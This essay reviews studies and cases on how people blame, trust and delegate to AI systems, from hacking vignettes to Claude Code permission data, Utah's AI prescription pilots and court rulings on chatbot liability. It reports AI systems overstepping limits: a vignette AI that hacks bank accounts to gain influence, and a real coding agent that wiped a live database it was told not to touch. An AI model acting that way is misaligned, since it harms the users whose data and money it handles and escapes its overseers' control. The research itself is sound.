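
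Joo's participants may have inferred from Tay's dog and hobbies that Tay was freer than a nameless program. If so, some of the extra blame for Tay may have come from perceived autonomy.

In the story, Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime, but Pauketat and colleagues did not measure blame. They asked about matters such as how people should treat AI systems and whether AI is harmful. Describing Corion as autonomous made participants see AI as more of a threat in all three experiments that included this description, though the effect was small. Describing its feelings did so only in the second experiment, where participants had to guess how autonomous it was, so it is plausible that the fear came from the autonomy they inferred. Both descriptions generally increased concern for how people treat AI, and the one about feelings increased it more in the last two experiments.

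### Orders, choices and a hacked bank account

Autonomy had a large effect on blame in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. British and American participants read about a user and an AI system involved in a theft from bank accounts. They rated how much blame the user and the AI system each deserved, using separate scales from 0 to 100.

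In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it obeys. Participants blamed the user much more than the AI (87 to 47). In another version, the user asks the AI only to make money, and the AI decides to do this by hacking. Here they blamed the AI more than the user (74 to 50).

The user's blame understandably fell, since asking a program to make money is innocent enough. The change in the AI's blame is more informative because the AI did the same hacking both times. Participants blamed it 27 points less when somebody else had chosen the crime.

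More autonomy did not always mean more blame. In a third version, the AI chooses the goal as well as the means. It reasons that money would give it more influence over society, and hacks the accounts to get it. Participants gave it an average blame score of 73, practically the same as when it chose only the means. They may have cared about who decided to break the law and not about how much else the AI decided.

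This experiment doesn't rule out perceived mind as an explanation, because an AI that thinks of hacking by itself also seems better at planning. Participants rated how far each party could have foreseen the outcome, and gave the AI 69 when it chose the means and 52 when it followed orders. Foresight requires a mind, so the greater autonomy seems to have also made people attribute more mental agency to the AI. In an earlier study of the version in which the AI chose the means, about 20% of participants' written explanations mentioned autonomy, while 26% mentioned what a party intended or could foresee.

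Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. The table compares the average blame for a human and for an AI in each role.

| What the party did | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. The gap was widest, at 40 points, when each was following orders, and narrowest, at 20 points, when each had chosen to hack. Following orders reduced blame a fair amount for the AI but hardly at all for the human.

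Carro and Lagnado explain this by perceived autonomy. A person whom an AI tells to rob a bank can refuse, so going ahead suggests that the person wants the money too. A program given the same instruction may seem unable to refuse. This is plausible, but Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants how autonomous they found either party, or how much of a mind they thought each had. Some participants may instead have blamed the human more because a human understands what it is like to lose one's savings.

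Another of their studies gives some evidence against a simple link between mental agency and blame. It split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the theft, and an "agentic tool", which carried out the plan. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more than the language model (79 to 70). They should have blamed the language model more if blame went to whichever part seemed to think more. The word "agentic" may have made the tool sound more independent, though, and people often hold whoever carries out an act more responsible than whoever proposes it.

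Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had found in safety tests that its AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not run the safety tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the theft in both versions. They judged the user less harshly than participants had in the earlier study without a developer, especially if the user had asked only for money. They judged the AI about the same as before.

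People may blame a user less when a careless company is also involved, but there is no sign here that the AI reduced blame for the company. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding another human party changes only how people judge other humans. Their study of the divided AI casts doubt on this, because blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28 when they split the AI in two without adding any human. Perhaps any extra party makes the user look less important. The participants with and without the extra party also came from separate studies, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

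### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

The hacking stories made clear who had done what, but at work it is often unclear whether a person or a program made a mistake. In such cases, people seem to hold the person more responsible. In Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, 1,801 people across four studies read about a bank employee who handles loans in a team of two, with either an AI system or another employee. An investigation finds that the team has, for example, discriminated against applicants or falsified their financial details, but does not identify which member was at fault.

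Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two. In some studies they imagined being the first employee, and in others they judged somebody else. The table gives the average share, out of 100, for the first employee, who was always human.

| Study and situation | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Study 2, another person, serious harm | 64.6 | 51.4 |
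| Study 2, another person, minor harm | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Study 3, oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Study 4, oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Study 4, another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The employee's share was between 7 and about 13 points higher with an AI teammate. Nyilasy and colleagues report the largest difference as 14 points in their summary of the results, but the averages in their main text differ by 13, and only 13 is consistent with their estimate for the whole study.

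The researchers did not preregister the studies, so readers cannot check whether they chose their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. The first study alone would be fairly weak evidence, but the difference went in the same direction in all four, and the researchers published their data.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the employee more responsible because an AI seems to have less autonomy than a colleague. The AI works within instructions and technical limits, whereas the employee can question or overrule it. In the second study, participants used sliders to compare the autonomy of the two team members. Replacing the colleague with an AI raised the employee's relative autonomy by 17.6 points, and each additional point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 points more responsibility. Multiplying these figures gives about 5.3 points, so even if the explanation is right,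 perceived autonomy accounts for less than half of the 12.2-point rise in the employee's responsibility.

In the fourth study, participants rated how much of a mind their teammate had. They rated the AI more than a point lower than the human colleague on a 7-point scale, but these ratings did not help predict how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that perceived autonomy, rather than perceived mind, explains the shift.

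The comparison somewhat favored autonomy over perceived mind. The researchers never measured autonomy and mind together, so they could not test which predicted responsibility better among the same people. The questions about autonomy and responsibility both asked people to compare the two team members on a slider, and people may have put the sliders in similar positions partly out of habit. The questions about mind used a different scale and concerned only the teammate. They also averaged planning and memory with understanding feelings and telling right from wrong, so the average could have hidden an effect of planning. A better test would vary how much freedom the same AI system has, for example whether it needs a manager's approval for each loan, and measure both autonomy and mind.

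Nyilasy and colleagues write that participants had no good reason to favour either team member, so an even split would have been rational. That depends on whether the AI can be a moral agent. If it cannot, as Johnson argues, it deserves none of the moral responsibility, and participants still gave it too much. Humans who work with an AI might also have a duty to check its decisions, which would make it reasonable to assign them a larger share.

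### Whether people use AI to excuse themselves

An employee who makes a mistake has a motive to blame the software. Dong and Bocian (2024) studied this kind of self-interest. Nyilasy and colleagues cite them for the finding that, when AI is involved, people attribute responsibility differently for their own actions than for other people's.

In the fourth study of AI teammates, participants who imagined sharing the mistake with an AI gave themselves about 8 points less of the responsibility than they gave another employee, Jo, in the same position. When the teammate was human, the difference was about 10 points, so being able to blame an AI did not make participants any more lenient toward themselves relative to Jo. An employee who really faced dismissal might behave differently.

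### Assistants that people regard as tools

People may give an AI some responsibility even if they regard it as a tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. In different versions, the assistant was on or off, and the car crashed or avoided a crash. The 746 participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

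If the car crashed, participants held the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. Yet they strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool, whether it was on or off. They held it no more responsible when it gave spoken warnings than when it used vibrations, so a human voice does not seem to explain the result.

In a second study, 194 people read about a crash involving a warning system without AI. Switching the system on did not make participants hold it more responsible. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points, but this change was not reliable in the main analysis. Participants therefore seem to have held the assistant more responsible when it was called "AI", though this conclusion comes from comparing two separate studies.

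Longin and colleagues suggest that the presence of AI may lead people to think that an independent agent is involved, or that the assistant could have acted differently, which is close to perceived autonomy. They didn't ask whether participants thought the assistant had a mind, and someone might call it a tool while believing that it notices things. Still, the result is hard to explain if people must accept a machine as a moral agent before they hold it responsible for anything.

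Participants also held the assistant much more responsible when the car avoided the crash than when it crashed, a difference of 86 points. They held the assistant and the driver about equally responsible for avoiding the crash, but held the driver clearly more responsible when the car crashed. Scapegoating would produce the reverse, with the machine blamed for the crash and the human credited for avoiding it.

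The AI reduced the driver's responsibility but increased the bank employee's, because the comparisons were different. The driver with a working assistant was compared with a driver whose assistant was off, while the employee with an AI was compared with one who had a human colleague. Both results make sense if people give an AI some of the responsibility, but less than they would give another person.

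That extra responsibility for humans may disappear when both parties act independently and it is clear which of them violated a norm. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people, using cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed an agent that violated a norm more than one that followed it, and the difference was about as large for machines as for humans. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they perceive as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

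The hacking experiments only partly support this. Giving the AI a choice halved the gap between it and a human who did the same thing, but 20 points remained. In both sets of experiments, it mattered a great deal whether the machine itself chose to break the rule. A hospital that wants to know how patients would judge its diagnostic AI after a mistake would therefore learn more by asking what they think the system was free to decide than whether they think it is conscious.

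## Whether social acceptance leads to greater autonomy for machines, 2001 to 2026

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop comes to think of the AI agent as a colleague who understands the business. The employee starts accepting its decisions about refunds, then lets it pay customers without asking, and after a few months stops checking what it has paid. A new manager sees the agent paying refunds by itself, assumes it makes its own choices, and blames it when a refund goes wrong. If the agent's independence also makes it seem to have more of a mind, people may come to accept it more and give it still more independence.

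On this account, the third step of the claim about machine minds is part of a loop. When people perceive a mind in a machine, they come to accept it, and so they delegate more to it and watch it less. Delegation makes the machine look more autonomous, which leads people to perceive more of a mind in it and assign it more responsibility.

Even if all the links are real, the loop adds little unless they are also strong. Psychologists would usually call it a large effect if a rise of one standard deviation at one stage produced a rise of half a standard deviation at the next. But even if that happened at all four stages (mind, acceptance, delegation and perceived autonomy), an initial rise in perceived mind would produce a further rise only one sixteenth as large after one circuit (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). With all later circuits included, the total gain would be about 7% of the initial rise.

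### Miss Parker and the machine doctor

In 2001, when no machine could pass Turing's imitation game, the computer scientists Ronald and Sipper asked in *Intelligence is not Enough* what use people would have for one that could. They concluded that once machines took part in social interactions, "trust and responsibility may well overshadow any raw reasoning ability".

In their story, Miss Parker wakes up ill. Her friends all recommend Dr Jackson, who has silver hair and a white coat, and his nurse tells her he is the best there is. She follows his treatment without hesitation. In another version, city hall sends her to a bare room containing a chair and a box called IQ175, which hums, scans her and prints out a diagnosis. The box has passed the same medical examinations as Dr Jackson, and experts cannot tell its diagnoses from his, but she leaves with grave doubts.

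The story changes much more than whether the doctor is human. A silent human stranger in a bare room might worry Miss Parker too, and she might trust a box that her friends had used for years. Ronald and Sipper's account of trust supports this reading. They distinguish institutional trust, which people place in long-established bodies such as hospitals and banks, from personal trust, which grows over months or years of dealing with someone. Miss Parker could come to trust the box in both ways without deciding whether it thinks. Ronald and Sipper point out that people already trust their lives to lifts and traffic lights. People learned to do so gradually, while manufacturers stopped making models that had too many accidents.

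Personal trust does require Miss Parker to know whom she is dealing with. In a third version, a reassuring man on her computer screen, who admits to being a machine, treats her for flu. When she calls again the next day, feeling worse, a chimpanzee answers and says it is the same Dr Jackson. Ronald and Sipper call this the "slippery mind" problem. They suggest putting the program in a physical box with a lamp that turns green if the right program is inside. The problem also arises when a company replaces the model behind a familiar name, because users came to trust the old model.

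Ronald and Sipper expected responsibility to become a problem after machines gained autonomy. At first, people could hold manufacturers responsible, much as they hold parents responsible for a child, but this would become harder as the machines grew more independent. They thought scrapping a machine after one mistake was too severe. In their hypothetical example, a medical board lets a machine doctor choose between retraining and retirement after it misses three cases of pneumonia.

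### Whether people accept decisions from a machine with more of a mind

Ronald and Sipper had only stories as evidence, but in 2018 Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reported nine experiments on whether people would let a machine decide matters of life, death and liberty. In one, a car has hit a boy and damaged his spine. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for the doctor or the computer to make such a decision.

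| Decision | Outcome | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Jason's operation | he dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | four children die, the terrorist lives | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Jason's operation | he recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human every time, even when the operation succeeded. In a further experiment, people found the decision more acceptable when the missile strike killed the terrorist and only slightly injured bystanders than when it killed children, but they still preferred the officer to the computer.

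Bigman and Gray think that people object partly because machines seem unable to think fully (mental agency) or to feel (experience). Using mediation analysis, they attributed about half of the gap in the parole experiment to the computer's lower perceived mental agency and about a tenth to its lower perceived experience. In the experiment where the missile killed the children, experience accounted for about two thirds of the gap and mental agency for much less. But that story described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When Bigman and Gray removed this description, the contributions of mental agency and experience were more equal.

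The link between perceived mind and acceptance is only a correlation, as in other mediation analyses. In the operation and missile experiments, participants rated the machine's mind after saying whether its decision was acceptable, so dislike of the decision may have lowered those ratings.

Two of the experiments tried to change people's acceptance directly. In one, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp. Some heard an expressive voice say that it had emotions, and others heard a flat voice say that it had none. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95 on a 5-point scale, but it did not reliably make the computer more acceptable as a decision-maker (2.43 against 2.29). People who saw more of a mind in HealthComp found it more acceptable, but something else about the expressive voice seems to have lowered acceptance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine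 with feelings makes people uneasy. They treat the result as inconclusive, and most people thought even the expressive machine felt very little.

The other experiment varied the machine's success rate. When Dr Jones and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose HealthComp to decide about Jason. The share was 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's remained 75%. A higher success rate therefore increased acceptance far more than an emotional voice did, although the two experiments measured acceptance differently.

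The success rate affected acceptance only when people could compare the doctor with the computer. In a version where each participant read about just one of them, a success rate of 95% made neither more acceptable than a rate of 75%, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. This may matter outside the laboratory, because a hospital manager choosing between a computer and a doctor sees both success rates, whereas a patient usually sees only one.

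Even when shown the comparison, 28% of participants chose the doctor over the machine, although the doctor was more likely to fail. A low opinion of machine minds may explain some of their reluctance. If so, perceived mind affects delegation mainly when it is missing, by making people hesitate to use a machine they know performs better. This is a weaker claim than saying that people give a machine more autonomy because they see a mind in it.

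People can also accept a machine's help without letting it make the decision. When Bigman and Gray asked another 100 people who should decide about Jason, 64 chose Dr Jones advised by HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone.

*How Humans Judge Machines*, which compares Americans' reactions to human and machine actions across dozens of experiments, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, a machine could win acceptance through good results alone, though good results did not close the gap for HealthComp. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes a paper by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey for the sake of a patient's autonomy. If this finding is reliable, the aversion to machine decisions depends on whose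 wishes the machine serves.

People also don't always trust a machine more when it seems to have more of a mind. They trusted the humanlike self-driving car Iris more than the plain one, but describing the assistant Corion as independent made people think it had more of a mind and see AI as more of a threat.

### What users do as they gain experience

People may allow a machine more autonomy in practice than they say they would in a questionnaire. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published data on how people supervise Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for its users. When Anthropic collected the data, the program asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

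According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the program fewer than 50 times chose automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. Among those who had used it 750 times, the figure was over 40%. This looks like acceptance leading to greater autonomy, but some of the increase may have occurred because people who dislike letting a program act alone stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group.

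Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, on about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between messages from the user), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people keep supervising as they gain experience, but stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the figures do not measure how closely experienced users were watching. Users who approve each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but once they switch the prompts off, they have to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were paying somewhat less attention.

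The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while half of all turns still lasted less than about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, though one might expect jumps if people had given the program more freedom because it suddenly seemed more intelligent. Anthropic suggests instead that heavy users came to trust the program, set it harder tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. It did not ask them whether they thought Claude had a mind.

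Habit may explain part of the change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. On its own, this figure is weak evidence of habit, because most of the requests were probably for safe commands that a careful person would also approve. Users were much more critical of the program's plans, and rejected 39% of them.

In a better test, with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more requests. The later refusals were more likely rare because testers were bored or used to the requests being harmless. It is hard to believe that they had come to see a mind in the program over those 50 requests.

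The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check and wanted to show that the check was safer. Still, the drop over a session fits the simple explanation that people stop looking closely after approving many requests without trouble.

People may delegate to machines out of habit and because it is useful, without believing that machines have minds. Anthropic reports in a later analysis that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Someone who must approve dozens of commands an hour has a good reason to turn off the approval requests, whether or not they think the program has a mind.

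### From 100 patients to a weekly sample

In October 2026, the state of Utah let an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne, without a visit to a doctor. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes it, the service starts at $4.99 a month and physicians supervise it in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
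2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This is a more modest version of Ronald and Sipper's machine clinic, since the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. As in the loop, people delegate more and watch less. But the company and the state settled the stages before the system had treated anyone in the pilot, so the numbers could not have come from a growing impression among patients or physicians that it understands acne.

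The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), does not treat the AI as anything like a colleague either. Its parties are two state bodies and the company. It relaxes certain rules for the company for twelve months but states that this is not an "endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. It also leaves patients free to seek legal remedies if the technology physically harms them.

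Utah had already started a similar pilot in which a system from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happened and the next 1,000 afterwards. The acne pilot therefore reaches each stage sooner. This does not show that officials had come to trust AI more, because a skin cream is usually less dangerous than a diabetes drug. But choosing a patient's first treatment takes more judgment than renewing one a doctor has already chosen.

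The published reasons for the earlier pilot were practical. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a co-founder of Doctronic blames patients' failure to take their medicine for more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. The announcement also promises faster renewals and less administrative work for clinicians. Officials may have had other reasons that they didn't publish, and few would say publicly that they approved a system because it seemed to have a mind.

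Doctronic's early record was moderately encouraging. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore did not support a recommended renewal in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

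A record of 100 patients is also short. If physicians found no serious mistakes among the first 100 acne patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be weak grounds for giving a system the same freedom with drugs that can kill.

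Public acceptance does not seem to have come first. When the renewal pilot began, physicians warned that it put patients at risk (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). By October, Utah had nevertheless added three more pilots, for acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). A government can give machines more autonomy while the people who know the work best still object. Patients may get used to the systems later, in which case greater autonomy would lead to acceptance.

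Cost and convenience explain the Utah case better than belief in machine minds does. The track record explains less than one might expect, because the state expanded its programme while the evidence was still limited. Competition may also have contributed, since a company that needs a physician for every prescription will struggle to match a price of $4.99 a month. The published reasons do not show how much it mattered.

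### Tools, coworkers and the people who decide

A person may give a machine a lot of work while insisting that it is only a tool. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people choose between describing AI as a tool and as something more like a coworker. They conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts.

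The professionals disagreed, and many were unsure. One, called Sergio in the study, dismissed talk of coworkers as "more a marketing ploy" and said he still saw AI as a tool. Another, Raymond, thought one chatbot deserved the status of "an early proto-entity". He also wanted AI systems to be able to refuse harmful orders, because a powerful tool without that ability would let a malicious person do enormous damage.

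Raymond argues for giving a machine more autonomy so that it could act as a moral agent, which comes close to the third step of the claim. But this autonomy is the power to refuse orders, such as an order to wipe a server. The shop's agent lacked that power, and the shop would have been better off if the agent had been able to refuse and had done so. The freedom to delete files without permission is different, and people can grant either freedom without the other.

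Anthis and colleagues found that people tend to place AI systems on a single line from tool to coworker. Other researchers, whom they cite, separate how much the machine does by itself from how much the human stays involved. In their scheme, both can be high, as when an experienced Claude Code user approves everything automatically but often interrupts. Such a user has no clear place on the single line. The line is also a poor guide to what a machine may do. A thermostat can run a building's heating all winter without anyone considering it a coworker, while a chatbot that somebody considers a close friend may only be able to talk.

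The study cannot show whether thinking of AI as a coworker leads people to give it more autonomy, because Anthis and colleagues did not measure how either description affects the development of AI. They also recruited professionals through LinkedIn events, and these participants probably think about AI more than most people do.

They do report an argument by Deborah Johnson, who had denied that computers can be moral agents, and Mario Verdicchio. The two want people to count the humans who build and run an AI system as part of it, along with the software. They warn that people debating the risks of AI can mistake the autonomy of humans, whose choices lead to the harm, for that of machines.

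Both practical cases fit this warning. Company staff proposed how Utah's acne system would work and state officials agreed, so the system will not move from one stage of supervision to the next by asserting its independence. Claude Code became more autonomous for many users on 14 August 2026 because Anthropic changed a default setting, so that an automated check replaced most requests for permission in new sessions. A user who had not chosen a setting could have a more independent program the next day without trusting it any more than before.

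Johnson and Verdicchio's argument still allows perceived mind to have an influence, because the people who make these choices also have beliefs about machines. An official who thinks that an AI understands patients may agree to a shorter period of supervision. But the argument does mean that researchers investigating whether acceptance leads to autonomy should study officials, managers and product designers as well as ordinary users. One professional, Paul, told Anthis and colleagues that an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation had broken up without agreeing on any standard. He said some members were frustrated that they could not somehow make the AI a moral agent. Paul himself considered "the person who gave the order" to be the guilty party.

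### When greater autonomy brings more blame

The feedback loop is complete only if greater autonomy makes a machine seem more responsible and more like it has a mind. Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019), in *Holding Robots Responsible*, predicted that people would see robots as more responsible for wrongdoing as the robots became more autonomous. They expected the judgment to depend on whether a robot seemed to be aware of its situation, act intentionally and have free will, as well as on how human it looked and how much harm it could do.

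Later experiments support part of this prediction. Participants blamed an AI that chose to hack bank accounts more than one that followed orders, and Corion's independence made it seem more able to feel.

But officials and companies often grant machines a different kind of autonomy. After its 500th patient, Utah's acne system will choose from the same short list of treatments as before, and only the physician's checking will have changed. An engineer would call the system more autonomous, but a patient may see no difference because it will not seem to choose its own goals or means any more freely. Removing supervision could therefore give people a new reason to blame the company that removed it, without changing how much they blame the machine. It is unsettled who would be legally responsible for a mistake, as the health law professor Michelle Mello said of the earlier pilot in Marketplace's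 *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

Even where people do blame the machine more, the blame may slow the loop. Someone who thinks the shop's agent chose to delete the records has a good reason to take away its permission to delete anything. Ronald and Sipper made a similar point about lifts and cars, whose makers withdraw a model after too many accidents. Autonomy would keep growing only if people responded to a machine's mistakes by trusting its judgment more, or if the mistakes were too rare to matter. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health lasts twelve months unless the parties extend it, so if patients and physicians come to blame the system for bad prescriptions, officials can end its autonomy by letting the agreement expire.

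## What happens to blame when the law will not let a machine carry it, 2017 to 2026

If Utah's acne system starts writing bad prescriptions, officials can end the agreement, but that would not compensate the patients already harmed. The system owns nothing, so any compensation has to come from a person or a company, even if the patients blame the system.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrote that it had made a catastrophic error of judgment, and news outlets ran headlines saying it had gone rogue. Only the company could give Lemkin a refund. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him one, apologised, and had the company separate test databases from live ones.

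### Wanting to punish something that cannot suffer

People may want to punish a machine even if they think it would be pointless. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, had 3,315 US residents read about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. Participants rated the agent on scales from 0 to 3:

| | AI program or robot | Human |
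|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Machines averaged more than half as high as humans on punishment, but little more than a quarter as high on awareness. Participants were therefore willing to punish machines that they thought had little awareness of what they were doing.

Before reading the story, participants who would judge a machine were asked what punishing one would achieve. On scales from −2 to 2, they doubted that it would deter machines (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine cannot pay damages. They did think that machines could learn from their wrongs (0.55), but those who believed this more strongly were no more eager to punish them (a correlation of −0.02). This suggests that participants did not take "punishment"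 to mean something like retraining.

Participants who thought punishment would deter machines wanted more of it (0.34), so part of the conflict comes from averaging the answers of people who disagree. But Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine even though they expected neither deterrence nor retribution from it.

The philosopher John Danaher had described a similar conflict in 2016 and called it the *retribution gap*. He argued that people who have been hurt look for a culprit who deserves to suffer, even when a responsibility gap means that no human can fairly be blamed, and that a machine cannot be such a culprit. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family even though its makers and its commander took every reasonable precaution. The relatives may want the killer punished, but dismantling the weapon would not make it suffer, and imprisoning the commander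 would punish an innocent person. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) adds that punishing developers or users may not satisfy people who want the AI itself punished.

Other philosophers think Danaher's worry is exaggerated. Lima and colleagues cite Kraaijeveld, who argues that people can control their desire for retribution, and Sætra, who argues that the conflict is dangerous only if it destabilises legal institutions. Lima and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on the worry, because participants had targets besides the machine. They thought that the people and companies connected with it, such as its manufacturer, deserved punishment too.

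Blaming other targets risks putting too much of the blame on whichever human was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez bore some of the blame, because the driver's phone had been streaming a television show, but Uber had designed a system that relied on one bored person to notice its mistakes.

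### Electronic persons

A legislature could instead make the machine itself liable. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this in its February 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. According to Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, the proposal was for "a specific legal status for robots in the long run". The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

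The proposal was about compensation, so its supporters did not have to believe that robots have minds or deserve blame. Companies, after all, are legal persons too. The resolution had no legal force of its own. *The timeline of e-personhood* (Maastricht University, 2019) reports that Mady Delvaux, who led the work on the resolution, wanted to start a debate about liability and was not presenting electronic personhood as the best solution.

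More than 150 experts in fields such as robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal status. They called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction for distorting people's view of robots (Euronews, 2018). By June, the letter had 257 signatories (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The signatories argued that a robot with the legal status of a human being might acquire human rights, in conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. This is a good objection to one version of the proposal, but lawmakers could have given robots a much more limited status, with a duty to pay and only the rights that duty required.

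The more serious objection is that a robot may not have enough money to compensate the people it injures. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes the proposed status as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. Suppose a delivery company gives each of its robots a fund of €10,000, and one of them causes injuries that cost €200,000. If the robot alone is liable, the victim has to bear the remaining €190,000, while the company loses only the robot and its fund. Compulsory insurance could cover the difference, but lawmakers can require a company to insure its robots without making them legal persons.

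The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020, the Parliament itself took the opposite position, stating in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

The best-known case in which a company tried to separate itself from its machine is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal over a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

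Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many accounts of the case attribute that claim to Air Canada, but the decision does not quote the airline as making it.

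Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. He did not have to consider whether the chatbot understood the policy. Persuading him that the chatbot was like an employee would not have helped Air Canada much, since employers are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers.

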